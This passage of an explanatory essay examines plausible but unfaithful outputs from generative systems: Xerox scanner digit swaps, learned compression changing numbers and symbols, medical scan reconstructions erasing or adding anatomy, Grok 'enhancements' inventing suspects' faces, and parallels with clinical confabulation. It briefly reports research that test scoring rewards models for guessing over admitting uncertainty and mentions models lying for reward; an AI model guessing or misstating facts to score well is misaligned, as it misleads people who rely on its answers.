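Xerox first blamed a compression setting called "normal" and recommended the factory setting, "higher". Kriesel then reproduced the error with that setting at 300 dots per inch. Xerox confirmed that an eight-year-old software bug could change numbers at every compression setting, and it released a patch that removed pattern matching. The bug affected hundreds of thousands of machines. Kriesel lists wrong invoices, building plans and medicine doses as possible consequences, but he does not document an injury. He does establish that where the machine reused a segment, nobody can prove from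 the file what the paper said. In 2015 Germany's federal office for information security banned JBIG2 for archiving, although the fault lay in how Xerox had used the format.

### Compression that redraws the details

Learned image compression uses an encoder and a decoder, much as a VQ-VAE does. When few bits are available, the decoder makes up details that fit the rest of the picture.

Hofer and Böhme (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, looked for cases where plausible filling-in changes the meaning of a compressed picture. They call an error a miscompression if a person would describe the relevant part of the decompressed picture differently from the same part of the original. They ran five compression schemes on three standard sets of test pictures and inspected 552 results by eye.

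In one picture, compression changed the number 2264-7668 to 2254-7664. The compressed file used 0.46 bits per pixel, compared with 11.9 for the lossless original. The wrong digits were easy to read, and Google's text-recognition program also read the number as 2254-7664. In a JPEG file of the same size, the number was hard to read, so a viewer could at least tell not to rely on it.

Hofer and Böhme sort miscompressions by what happens to the signal:

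- *Amplitude* errors change brightness, colour or the strength of fine detail. A car's lit brake lights went dark, a cross disappeared from a church tower, and the people in a park vanished.
- *Geometry* errors move, turn or distort things. One person's nose and chin ended up pointing in a different direction.
- *Shape* errors change outlines. Arrow-shaped traffic lights became round ones, which give drivers a different instruction.

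A separate flag marks errors in symbols such as letters, digits, road signs and religious jewellery, because a tiny change to a symbol can reverse its meaning.

An 8 on a camera lens became a 6 in a file with only 0.09 bits per pixel. At that rate, an even share for the 64 × 64 pixel crop containing the digit would be about 369 bits, compared with 98,304 bits in uncompressed colour. The encoder can allocate more bits to detailed areas, but it evidently did not keep enough to tell the two digits apart. The decoder filled the gap using a prior about what digits look like. Nothing suggests that it assigned 2254 a higher probability than 2264, so this case differs from the 5 above circles, where the training set strongly favoured one particular wrong answer.

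Most of the examples come from two schemes: HiFiC, whose decoder generates the whole picture in one pass, and CDC, which uses a diffusion model. Another of the five schemes predicts parts of its code autoregressively, but only to pack the code into fewer bits, a lossless step that cannot alter a digit. Hofer and Böhme warn of wrongful convictions if surveillance cameras adopt such compression methods. They point out that a bystander's photograph helped police identify a suspect in the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, and that the important part made up only 0.2% of its pixels.

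In *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested compression at bit rates close to zero. They first retrained five existing schemes to use fewer bits than they were designed for, and these produced deformed objects and impossible scenes. The researchers then built a diffusion-based scheme that still produces recognisable pictures from 16 bits. At that setting, it stores a 256 × 256 photograph as four code numbers, each from a codebook of 16. Everything else in the picture comes from what the networks learned in training, which used 23.2 million pictures in the last stage alone.

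Zhang and colleagues had a vision-language model judge the results for 30,000 photographs. One score measured whether the content was recognisable, another whether it looked natural and intact, and a third whether it matched the source. As the bit rate fell, the first two scores hardly changed, while the third declined steadily. The images stayed plausible as they became less faithful, and a viewer could not tell from the picture alone how much it differed from the source. The older schemes performed worse, but a viewer could see that something had gone wrong.

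Some of these losses depend on what a compression scheme is trained to preserve. *End-to-End Semantic Preservation in Text-Aware Image Compression Systems* (2025) compares an ordinary learned scheme with one trained to keep text readable, both at about 0.008 bits per pixel. In two example pictures, a text-recognition program read 2% and 3% of the text correctly with the ordinary scheme, and all of it with the text-trained scheme. The program read only 70% and 48% correctly in the original files, which were already compressed but had about 50 times as many bits per pixel. The text-trained scheme had therefore redrawn the letters in a form the program could read more easily. This is useful for reading a sign but less useful for examining someone's handwriting.

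### Grooves and bowel loops in medical scans

An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, which describe patterns from broad shapes to fine detail, and a computer assembles the picture from them. Skipping some measurements shortens the scan but leaves gaps, which a neural network can fill.

In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration tested a way to detect hallucinations in children's brain scans. They kept about a third of the measurements from complete scans and used a network trained on adult brains to reconstruct the images. Their program divided each reconstruction into small patches and compared them with the complete scan at increasingly fine levels of detail. It flagged any patch that stopped matching at too coarse a level.

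| Reconstruction | Measurements kept | Patches flagged, out of 196 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation, no prior | Nearly all | 2 (1%) |
| Direct calculation, no prior | Half | 22 (11%) |
| Direct calculation, no prior | A third | 60 (31%) |
| Neural network, prior from adult brains | A third | 43 (22%) |
| Hand-written rule favouring smooth areas | A third | 42 (21%) |

The network's picture looked as good as the original, but one groove in the surface of the brain had disappeared and the grey matter beside it had changed. The network produced fewer flagged patches than direct calculation from the same data. But a missing groove is harder to notice than the usual errors of direct calculation, because the result still looks like real anatomy.

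It is less certain that the adult prior removed the groove. Kc and colleagues also used an older method that traces false structures to the prior or to faults in the measuring process, and it did not detect the missing groove. The network may instead have smoothed away faint detail. The percentages also depend on the threshold for flagging a patch, and they come from only four scans. A medical officer who reviewed the flagged patches with the researchers found anomalies in most of them.

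The effect of unfamiliar material was clearer in a second experiment, in which a network enlarged CT scans fourfold. Kc and colleagues tested it on 188 images from one patient, processed in two ways. The program flagged 3.7% of the patches with the smooth processing used in the network's training, and 6.5% with a sharper kind. In one image, a single loop of bowel became two. Elsewhere fat appeared as air, which could mislead a radiologist because air in the wrong place is a warning sign. Both networks produce a picture in one pass, so neither is autoregressive. No patient's treatment depended on the results.

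Iagaru and colleagues tried the reverse. They inserted a cyst or a mass into an MRI picture, simulated the shortened scan and reconstructed the picture to see whether the addition would survive. The reconstruction was nearly the same as without the insertion. The simulated measurements contained a trace of the cyst, but the network treated it as noise. This resembles the outweighed and unused clues in the earlier analysis more than a detail the scan never recorded. Iagaru and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the altered pictures are realistic, so a network might do better with a real cyst.

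### Sharpened photographs of strangers

On 10 September 2025, someone shot and killed the American activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. The next day the FBI published grainy security-camera pictures of a person in a cap and sunglasses whom it had not yet identified. Users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to enhance the pictures.

DW's *Fact check* (2025) compared one of the enhanced pictures with the FBI's original. The enhanced version added a watch on the left wrist, a meaningless symbol on the cap and a person in black trousers in the background. PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* reports that Grok changed the sunglasses and the flag on the shirt, and produced a different person's face. A sheriff's office in Utah shared an enhanced picture as a "much clearer image of the suspect". After police arrested a man, people compared his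 photograph with the invented face and claimed that the police had the wrong person.

The blurred face could have matched many faces, and Grok filled in one that looked natural. The watch is harder to explain this way. If the bare wrist was visible in the FBI's picture, Grok changed a detail it had received, as the image editors did in the copying tests. In December 2024 Grok's maker, xAI, described Aurora, the image model it had built into the chatbot, as an autoregressive network that predicts the next token. The enhanced pictures may therefore come from an autoregressive model, although DW and PolitiFact do not report which model Grok used.

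An image of a masked face contains no information about the covered features. In January 2026, users asked Grok to "unmask" an immigration agent who had shot a woman in Minneapolis, and it generated a face. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that the picture spread along with a name, and that at least two uninvolved men with that name became targets of public anger. NPR could not establish where the name came from. The false face may have made the name seem more credible, but there is no evidence that anyone derived the name from the face.

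Image enhancement can change objects too. In September 2026, police in Auckland posted a picture of a recovered bass guitar, a Fender worth 4,299 New Zealand dollars. A staff member had used AI to improve the blurry photograph, and the tool put the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, on the instrument. News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026) quotes commenters who thought the police had badly overvalued it. The logo was a symbol in Hofer and Böhme's sense because it took up very little of the picture but changed what the object appeared to be.

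### Why cases give no error rate

Cases like these show that the error occurs, but not how often. They also overrepresent errors that contradict something else, such as a small room labelled with a large number, because these are easier to notice. If the Xerox machine had changed 21.11 to 21.14, probably nobody would have noticed. Hofer and Böhme's 552 pictures don't provide a rate either, because the researchers were collecting examples and did not count how often each kind occurred. They describe their evidence as existential.

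There are more studies in medicine, but the numbers are hardly better. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, reviewed 263 studies and found only 18 that recorded both an image-quality score and an assessment by human readers on the same data. The usual scores average over the whole picture, so a small error barely changes them. They calculate that erasing a stroke lesion of 100 cubic millimetres would change one common score by about 0.03 decibels, far too little to notice. They stress that this calculation shows what the scores can miss and does not estimate how often lesions disappear in hospitals.

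### Forcing agreement with the measurements

The most common safeguard in medical imaging is data consistency, which makes the finished picture agree with what the scanner measured. If x is the true picture, A the measuring process and y the measurements, then apart from noise

y = Ax

When a network proposes a picture x̂, the program corrects it:

x̂′ = x̂ + A⁺(y − Ax̂)

Here A⁺ turns a difference in measurements back into a difference in the picture. In the simplest kind of MRI, the correction replaces the network's values with the scanner's at every measured frequency. *Enhanced muscle MRI using deep learning* describes a manufacturer's system that alternates network stages with such corrections.

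Suppose a scanner measures only the sum of two pixels and gets 10. The network outputs 7 and 5, which add up to 12, so the correction subtracts 1 from each and returns 6 and 4. The true values may have been 9 and 1. The correction makes the sum match the measurement, but the difference between the pixels still comes from the prior.

The Bochum program has perfect data consistency in this sense, because it copies every kept index into the final grid, but it still puts squares under the 5. Data consistency prevents a network from producing output that conflicts with the measurements, as Iagaru and colleagues' network did with the cyst, but it cannot recover information that was never measured.

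Kc and colleagues examined a CT method that combines a learned prior with constraints from the scanner's physics, using only 36 viewing angles. Their program flagged nothing at a lenient threshold, but it flagged several regions when they required finer detail to match. A medical officer confirmed false dark bands and changes to the bowel. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reproduces a similar example from a knee scan, in which a method that models the scanner removed the signs of a torn meniscus.

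Results are better when less data is missing. Arefeen, Levac and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Probabilistic Generative Models for Accelerated, in-NICU Permanent Magnet Neonatal MRI*, kept about two thirds of the measurements from scans of newborns. At every step, their diffusion model moved the image closer to the measured data. Two radiologists compared 36 reconstructed slices with the same slices from the complete scans. They reported a missing structure in only 1.4% of their scores, and it was slight, but they reported an added structure in about 15%, usually also slight. Some of these additions may have been real, since noise in the complete scans could have hidden faint detail.

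### Uncertainty maps

Another approach leaves the image unchanged and marks where it may be wrong. Arefeen and colleagues generated five reconstructions from the same measurements and calculated how much they varied at each point. In their example, the variation was larger where the error was larger. However, a map of this variation could miss errors that persist across samples, as the miscompressions did when Hofer and Böhme changed the random noise in CDC.

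A method called conformal prediction adds a guarantee by calibrating the map on pictures whose originals are known. For one pixel, let x be the true value, x̂ the reconstructed value and s the map's estimate of the uncertainty. The program calculates

r = |x − x̂| / s

for each of, say, 99 calibration pictures and takes the 90th smallest result, λ. For a new picture from the same population, the range from x̂ − λs to x̂ + λs then contains the true value with a probability of at least 90%. This holds however poor the network is, because a poor network simply gets wider ranges.

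The guarantee is an average over the population, which is a serious weakness for unusual pictures. In the earlier example, 98% of 5s stand above squares. If the trace contains nothing of the background, a map that marks the squares as certain under every 5 is right for 98 pictures in 100, so it satisfies a 90% guarantee while failing for every 5 above circles. A 99% guarantee would rule this map out, but since the trace is the same for both kinds of picture, the program would then have to mark the background as uncertain under the ordinary 5s too. A user who sees the same warning on every picture may soon ignore it.

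The guarantee also doesn't hold when the new images differ from the calibration set, as scans of children's brains differ from scans of adults'. And it applies to each pixel separately, so a radiologist can't use it to find the probability that a whole lesion is false.

### Labels on generated parts

A program that fills a hole in a photograph can easily mark the hole. Most of the cases above have no clear boundary around the filled-in part, because a learned decoder redraws every pixel and each frequency an MRI scanner skips affects the whole picture. The Xerox format is an exception because the file records where it reuses a segment, so a program could highlight those places.

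Hofer and Böhme propose labelling whole pictures instead, with a note in the file, a watermark or an icon. They also suggest running a detector during compression, while the original is still available for comparison, and using more bits wherever the meaning has changed. The second proposal would address the cause, but they tested neither. When they tried using ChatGPT to detect changes, it caught the missing church cross but not the altered watch.

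Labels have worked poorly so far. Xerox had warned in a settings menu and in a manual of about 300 pages that characters could be substituted, yet its own support staff did not know this could happen. The picture the Utah sheriff's office shared carried a Grok watermark, but the office added a correction only later. In September 2026, a sheriff in North Carolina chose a simpler rule and stopped using AI to enhance photographs of suspects. Weston (2026) reports in *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence* that the office also withdrew an altered picture it had posted to help identify people connected to a break-in.

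## How far the comparison with confabulation and hallucination holds

When a neural network removes a groove from a brain scan or a chatbot invents a fact, engineers usually call the error a hallucination. Some researchers prefer "confabulation", the neurological term for false memories that a patient sincerely reports. Both terms liken a machine's error to a human one, and so suggest a cause and a way to detect it.

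### Two borrowed words

*Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* defines a confabulation as a false memory that someone produces without intending to deceive. It usually follows brain damage, such as from a burst aneurysm or Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that mostly affects heavy drinkers. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, also count false statements about the present and the future, and actions that follow from them, as confabulations. One patient, MB, tried to leave the hospital to buy clothes because he believed a taxi was waiting downstairs.

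In psychology, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there. Computer-vision researchers used the word for a technique before it came to describe errors. In 2000 Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade published "Hallucinating Faces", on enlarging tiny photographs of faces by adding detail learned from other faces. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also trace the term to filling in ungrounded details, and note that it now covers a vast array of failures. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use it for plausible falsehoods, including both those that contradict the user's prompt and those that contradict the training data or the world.

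Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, whose earlier work *Innovation* (2026) builds on, define hallucination more strictly. They count a statement as a fact if the source of the training documents could produce it, and as a hallucination otherwise. The training set of digit pictures contained 5s only above squares, so a 5 above squares would count as a fact even if the original had circles, and a faithful copy of the 5 above circles would count as a hallucination. The definition therefore measures something close to plausibility and can't be used to find unfaithful completions.

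### Missing information

The argument for treating image completion as confabulation has four premises: information about an original is missing, a prior learned from other cases supplies it, nothing in the output marks what the prior supplied, and someone takes the output for recall. The example of the 5 above circles seems to meet all four when the trace contains only the upper half, because the squares invented in place of the circles look as certain as the stored 5 and a viewer has no reason to doubt them.

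Missing information poorly predicts when patients will confabulate. Dalla Barba and La Corte point out that confabulating patients, like healthy people, answer "I don't know" to questions such as "What did you do on March 13, 1985?", which counts against an old theory that they fill gaps to avoid embarrassment. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* accepts that gap-filling explains some false statements in conversation, but reports no link between gap-filling and the confabulations that patients act on. A PixelCNN, by contrast, fills every gap because its program has no way to leave one unfilled.

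The digit model and the clinical evidence differ most when nothing is left of the original. Given an empty trace, the PixelCNN invents a whole picture. The trace represents what the hippocampus stores, so the nearest human case is someone who has lost the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. According to Dalla Barba and La Corte, such patients are deeply amnesic but don't confabulate. The patients who do confabulate still have at least part of a working hippocampus, and a review of 79 of them found no hippocampal damage. Dalla Barba and La Corte's theory depends on this pattern, but they discuss the apparent exceptions, in which the damage was incomplete or poorly documented.

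Language models hallucinate both when they lack the correct information and when they have it. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined nine models at the step where each one settles on an answer. The correct answer had a probability of at least 20% in 16% to 47% of the hallucinations, depending on the model. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports models that gave a wrong answer with high certainty although they had the right knowledge. These errors resemble the cases in which a trace contains a piece of circle and the model outweighs or ignores it.

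### Habits in place of events

The content of most confabulations fits the idea of a learned prior well. In the studies Dalla Barba and La Corte review, bizarre stories made up less than 5% of confabulations. In the most common kind, the patient reported a habit as a single event. A hospital patient asked about the previous day might say he went to work and had dinner at home.

One experiment tested this confusion directly by having patients study a list in which some items appeared once and others four times, then tell the two kinds apart. Patients who confabulated tended to judge the repeated items as unique, while amnesic patients who did not confabulate did not make this error. The confabulators' error resembles that of a PixelCNN that returns the usual background as if it belonged to one particular picture.

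Other confabulations look more like a real memory in the wrong place. CA, a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, said that her illness had begun with a sore throat, that she couldn't go to school and that her mother had called the doctor. If this once happened to her, the closest equivalent is an image model that is given one picture and returns a near-exact copy of a different picture from its training data, rather than an average of many.

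*Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, who had been married for 30 years and had four children, but said he had been married for four months. When asked how he could already have four children, he said they were adopted, which was also false. An autoregressive model can compound an error in a similar way, because the first invented piece of a square makes further squares more probable. But Henry was defending a claim against a challenge, whereas the PixelCNN only continues a sequence that nobody has questioned.

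### Belief and monitoring

A listener often can't detect a confabulation from its content. One patient, MG, told the radiologist while waiting for a brain scan that he had brought a friend to the hospital, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed MG's problems and sent him for the scan. The friend didn't exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing. A picture completed by a generative model is similar to a patient's story in this respect, because only someone with independent knowledge of the original can find the error.

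Confabulation and generative completion differ in who mistakes the result for recall. Patients believe their confabulations, often firmly, and MB acted on his. The Bochum program holds no beliefs about the squares, so only the person looking at the picture can be mistaken about them. The healthy participants in the virtual flat fall somewhere in between, since they were least sure of their plausible errors.

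Many clinical theories attribute the patients' conviction to a failure of monitoring, the process that checks a memory before a person accepts it. Morris Moscovitch and colleagues propose that patients have lost the ability to search memory effortfully and therefore accept the first idea that comes to mind. Armin Schnider's group proposes that the brain normally filters out memories that do not apply to the present, 200 to 300 milliseconds after they surface.

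Dalla Barba and La Corte doubt that anyone could verify a memory of last night's dinner that quickly. They also object that monitoring theories treat the frontal lobe as a little person who sorts true memories from false ones. In one study, a patient who confabulated and patients with frontal damage who did not were equally bad at telling real events from imagined ones. Failed monitoring may therefore contribute to confabulation but not be enough to cause it on its own.

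A plain completion model has no monitoring that could fail, and it draws squares because its training succeeded, whereas a patient confabulates because something has gone wrong. A programmer could add monitoring, but the obvious check, rejecting pictures to which the PixelCNN assigns a low probability, would accept the squares and reject a faithful copy of the circles. A useful check would have to track which indices came from the trace, and the program already has that information.

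Some language models do have something like a monitor. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a circuit inside one of its models that produces "I don't know" by default. A familiar name switches the circuit off. This can happen even when the model lacks the fact in question, and the model then makes up an answer. The circuit is closer to the monitoring theories than anything in the digit simulations, although it responds to the question and does not inspect a finished memory.

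Ordinary memory may be a better comparison for image completion than a clinical disorder. Healthy people, working from memory, placed toasters in kitchens where they had seen none, and *Stranger than Fiction* describes non-clinical confabulation as much more widespread than the clinical kind. The models' resemblance to patients therefore partly reflects a tendency that patients share with healthy people.

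### Why language models guess

In the example of the 5 above circles, anyone who has the original can compare it with the output. Training on a document slightly changes a language model's weights but leaves no separate record of the document in the model. When the model states a birthday, it is therefore usually not recalling an occasion on which it learned the date. The date can be true or false, but there may be no stored episode to compare it with. Summarising a document is more like image completion, because the summary can be compared with the document.

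Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

They trace such guesses first to pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. A language model can sort them if the tester counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

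err ≥ 2 · err_c − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_c is the share of the test statements that it misclassifies. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays, so |V| / |E| is small. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid and how often they occur in the training text. Training tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its loss just by rescaling those probabilities.

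A person's name doesn't indicate their birthday. If the training text doesn't mention the date, the model can't tell the correct date from incorrect ones, and the inequality then implies that it will write many errors. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the text estimates how much the text leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million training examples, the theorem's correction terms lower this minimum to about 18% for a model with δ = 0.

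This explanation only partly matches the one for the squares. In both cases, the errors come from fitting the training data well. But Kalai and colleagues assume the training text has no errors, so a model that matched its distribution exactly would make none either. A perfectly trained PixelCNN would still usually get the circles wrong, because an unfaithful picture can be valid. More training data would therefore help with birthdays but not with the circles.

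Kalai and colleagues give a second reason, which concerns the later stage in which developers refine a model and test it. Of ten widely used tests they reviewed, nine mark each answer simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under such a rule even a wild guess has a better expected score than an honest blank. They propose that each question should state a confidence target t and a penalty of t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model is right with probability p, its expected score is

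p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a mistake costs nine points, and a model with a one-in-365 chance of naming the right birthday does better to abstain. The rule would not help with the 5 above circles. A model that gives squares a probability of 98% clears the 90% target and answers "squares".

A version of this work has since appeared in *Nature*. Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* (2026) reports that the *Nature* version recommends "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in advance, and that Vempala calls hallucinations inevitable. The 2025 paper limits that claim to models that have only been pretrained. A program that looked up answers from a fixed set and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be much less useful.

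### Counting different answers

The three birthdays were all wrong, but the disagreement among them was itself a warning. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D.

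Their method asks the model the same question ten times. A second language model then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group. If P(c) is the probability of group c, the *semantic entropy* is

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Ten answers with the same meaning have a semantic entropy of 0. If each answer counts equally, the entropy is 0.61 when seven answers share one meaning and three share another, and 2.30 when all ten have different meanings.

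Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They scored it by AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, and ordinary entropy, which treats every difference in wording as a different answer, averaged 0.69. The test counted all wrong answers, including those a model repeats every time, so a good share of these models' errors must have varied between samples. The researchers had removed the passages that contained the answers, because the models made too few errors to study when given them.

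Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy doesn't cover errors a model makes consistently. In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Tan, Sun and colleagues tested it on wrong answers that stayed the same in all 15 samples. It had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. The scores are low partly because of how the errors were selected. Errors that never vary have zero entropy, so a correct answer can only tie with them or look less certain. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more, so the method can catch a smaller share of their errors.

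Common misconceptions produce the same problem. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found an AUROC of only 0.58. A model trained on many repetitions of a false claim repeats it with little variation. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that five identical wrong answers have the same entropy as five identical right ones, so the method treats both as reliable.

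### When nearly every sample shows squares

Repeated sampling also works on pictures if a program groups the completions by background. The table applies this method to the earlier illustrative example. The original has circles throughout, but squares start with a probability of 98%, and each circle element in the trace favours circles by five to one.

| Circle elements kept | Samples that show circles | Semantic entropy | Chance that all ten samples show squares |
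|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.11 | 82% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 0.25 | 55% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 0.55 | 9% |
| 3 | 55.8% | 0.71 | Under 0.1% |
| 4 | 86.3% | 0.41 | Under 0.1% |

The entropy is lowest when the trace contains no elements of the circles, and the completions are then almost always wrong. As elements are added, the entropy rises to its peak among these rows at three, where circles have just become the most probable background. With four elements, 86% of the samples are faithful, yet the entropy is still more than three times as high as with none. A user who trusted the completions that varied least would therefore choose the least faithful of these five cases.

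Like the uncertainty maps for medical scans, the method can be right on average and still fail when the original is unusual. Birthdays are a favourable case because the prior over dates is nearly flat, so a model that hasn't learned the answer produces many different ones. But if a model has no information about a particular background and a strong prior about what it should be, it produces the same background repeatedly.

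A second model may help detect a language model's consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same wrong answer in every sample, the larger Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues used this finding to build a detector that uses the internal activity of both models, and it detected consistent errors better than one that used only the first model's activity. For the 5 above circles, a second network trained on the same pictures would probably draw the same squares, but one trained on different pictures might draw something else, which would be a useful warning.

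### Whether a filled-in recall is remembering

Philosophers disagree about whether someone remembers an event if general knowledge supplied most of what comes to mind. In 1966 C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher set out the causal theory, in which an experience must leave a trace that later causes the recollection, and the trace must carry content with a structure that matches the event. Kourken Michaelian's simulationism does not require a trace. In this view, remembering means simulating a past event with a generally reliable system, and the information can come from any source. Markus Werning's Trace Minimalism falls between the two. It requires a causal link to the experience, but the trace contains only sparse information, which general knowledge has to turn into a scene with recognisable objects.

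These views classify an ordinary 5 above squares differently. Suppose the trace contains nothing of the background and the model correctly returns squares. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, argues that a confabulation lacks the proper dependence on an earlier representation but can still happen to be true. The model would have drawn the same squares if the original had contained circles, so by this test the background is confabulated even though it is correct. A simulationist could reply that the background counts as remembered because a process that is right 98% of the time is reliable enough.

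Trace Minimalism gives a less definite answer. The upper half of the picture links the recall to the original, and Righetti and colleagues (including Werning) state their requirements for the remembered scene as a whole. They don't say whether each part of the scene needs its own trace.

Michaelian also makes a slippery-slope argument that since nobody can say how much of a memory must come from the original experience, perhaps none of it has to. Righetti and colleagues answer that in their simulation of two-digit numbers, the minimum was about 38% of the code. But this figure depends on the accuracy they required and on how predictable the picture was. For the squares under an ordinary 5, the minimum by the same standard is zero, since the prior alone is right more than 80% of the time. A simulationist can also grant that an unpredictable number can't be recalled reliably without information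 about it, and still deny that the information must come from the person's own experience, since a friend's account might also supply it.

The claim that the trace has no content is just as hard to settle by simulation, because people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about what "content" means. Righetti and colleagues base the claim on a classifier that can't reliably identify the digits until the transformer has filled the gaps. They define content as requiring categories, such as "a 5", and rules for combining them. But the trace consists of code numbers, each of which the decoder maps to a particular kind of stroke. A defender of the causal theory could answer that half the strokes of a 5 are already content.

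Simulations let researchers measure how much a completed picture depends on the original, which is much harder to do with a person's memory. A researcher can hold the prior fixed, replace a few circle indices with square ones, and count how often the completed background changes. The degree of dependence can differ between the digit and its background in the same picture.

The two-digit simulation also departs from Werning's theory by keeping a random selection of indices. Werning compares minimal traces to error signals, which correct the brain's predictions about the past. Spens and Burgess's story model, whose retellings drift towards the network's expectations, is closer to this idea because it stores the phrases that the network predicts worst.

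### The case for and against "confabulation"

The best argument for "confabulation" is that the usual term, "hallucination", is misleading. A hallucinating person has a perceptual experience, and Kalai and colleagues note that the error in language models is fundamentally different. "Confabulation" draws attention to the filling in, because it describes a plausible account given without intent to deceive. Farquhar and colleagues add a practical reason for a narrower term. An arbitrary guess, a misconception learned from the training data and a lie told for a reward may look the same to a user, but they have different causes and so need different remedies.

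"Confabulation" implies a patient, an illness and a sincere belief, none of which applies to the digit model. Farquhar and colleagues mention the complaint that "hallucination" encourages people to see machines as human, and the same complaint applies to "confabulation". The word may also lead engineers to look for a fault when the model is doing what its training rewarded.

The technical meanings also conflict, which is a more practical difficulty. The squares under the 5 are confabulated by Bernecker's test, because they do not depend on the original background, but not in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, which requires answers to vary, because the model returns them almost every time. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the word for answers that vary, so some people who build detectors share this meaning. A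 doctor who heard that a program "detects confabulations" might reasonably expect it to catch stable, plausible falsehoods like those that patients tell, but it misses these.

For image completion, "plausible but unfaithful" is the safer description. It implies nothing about what the model believes, and it applies whether the error varies between samples or stays the same.
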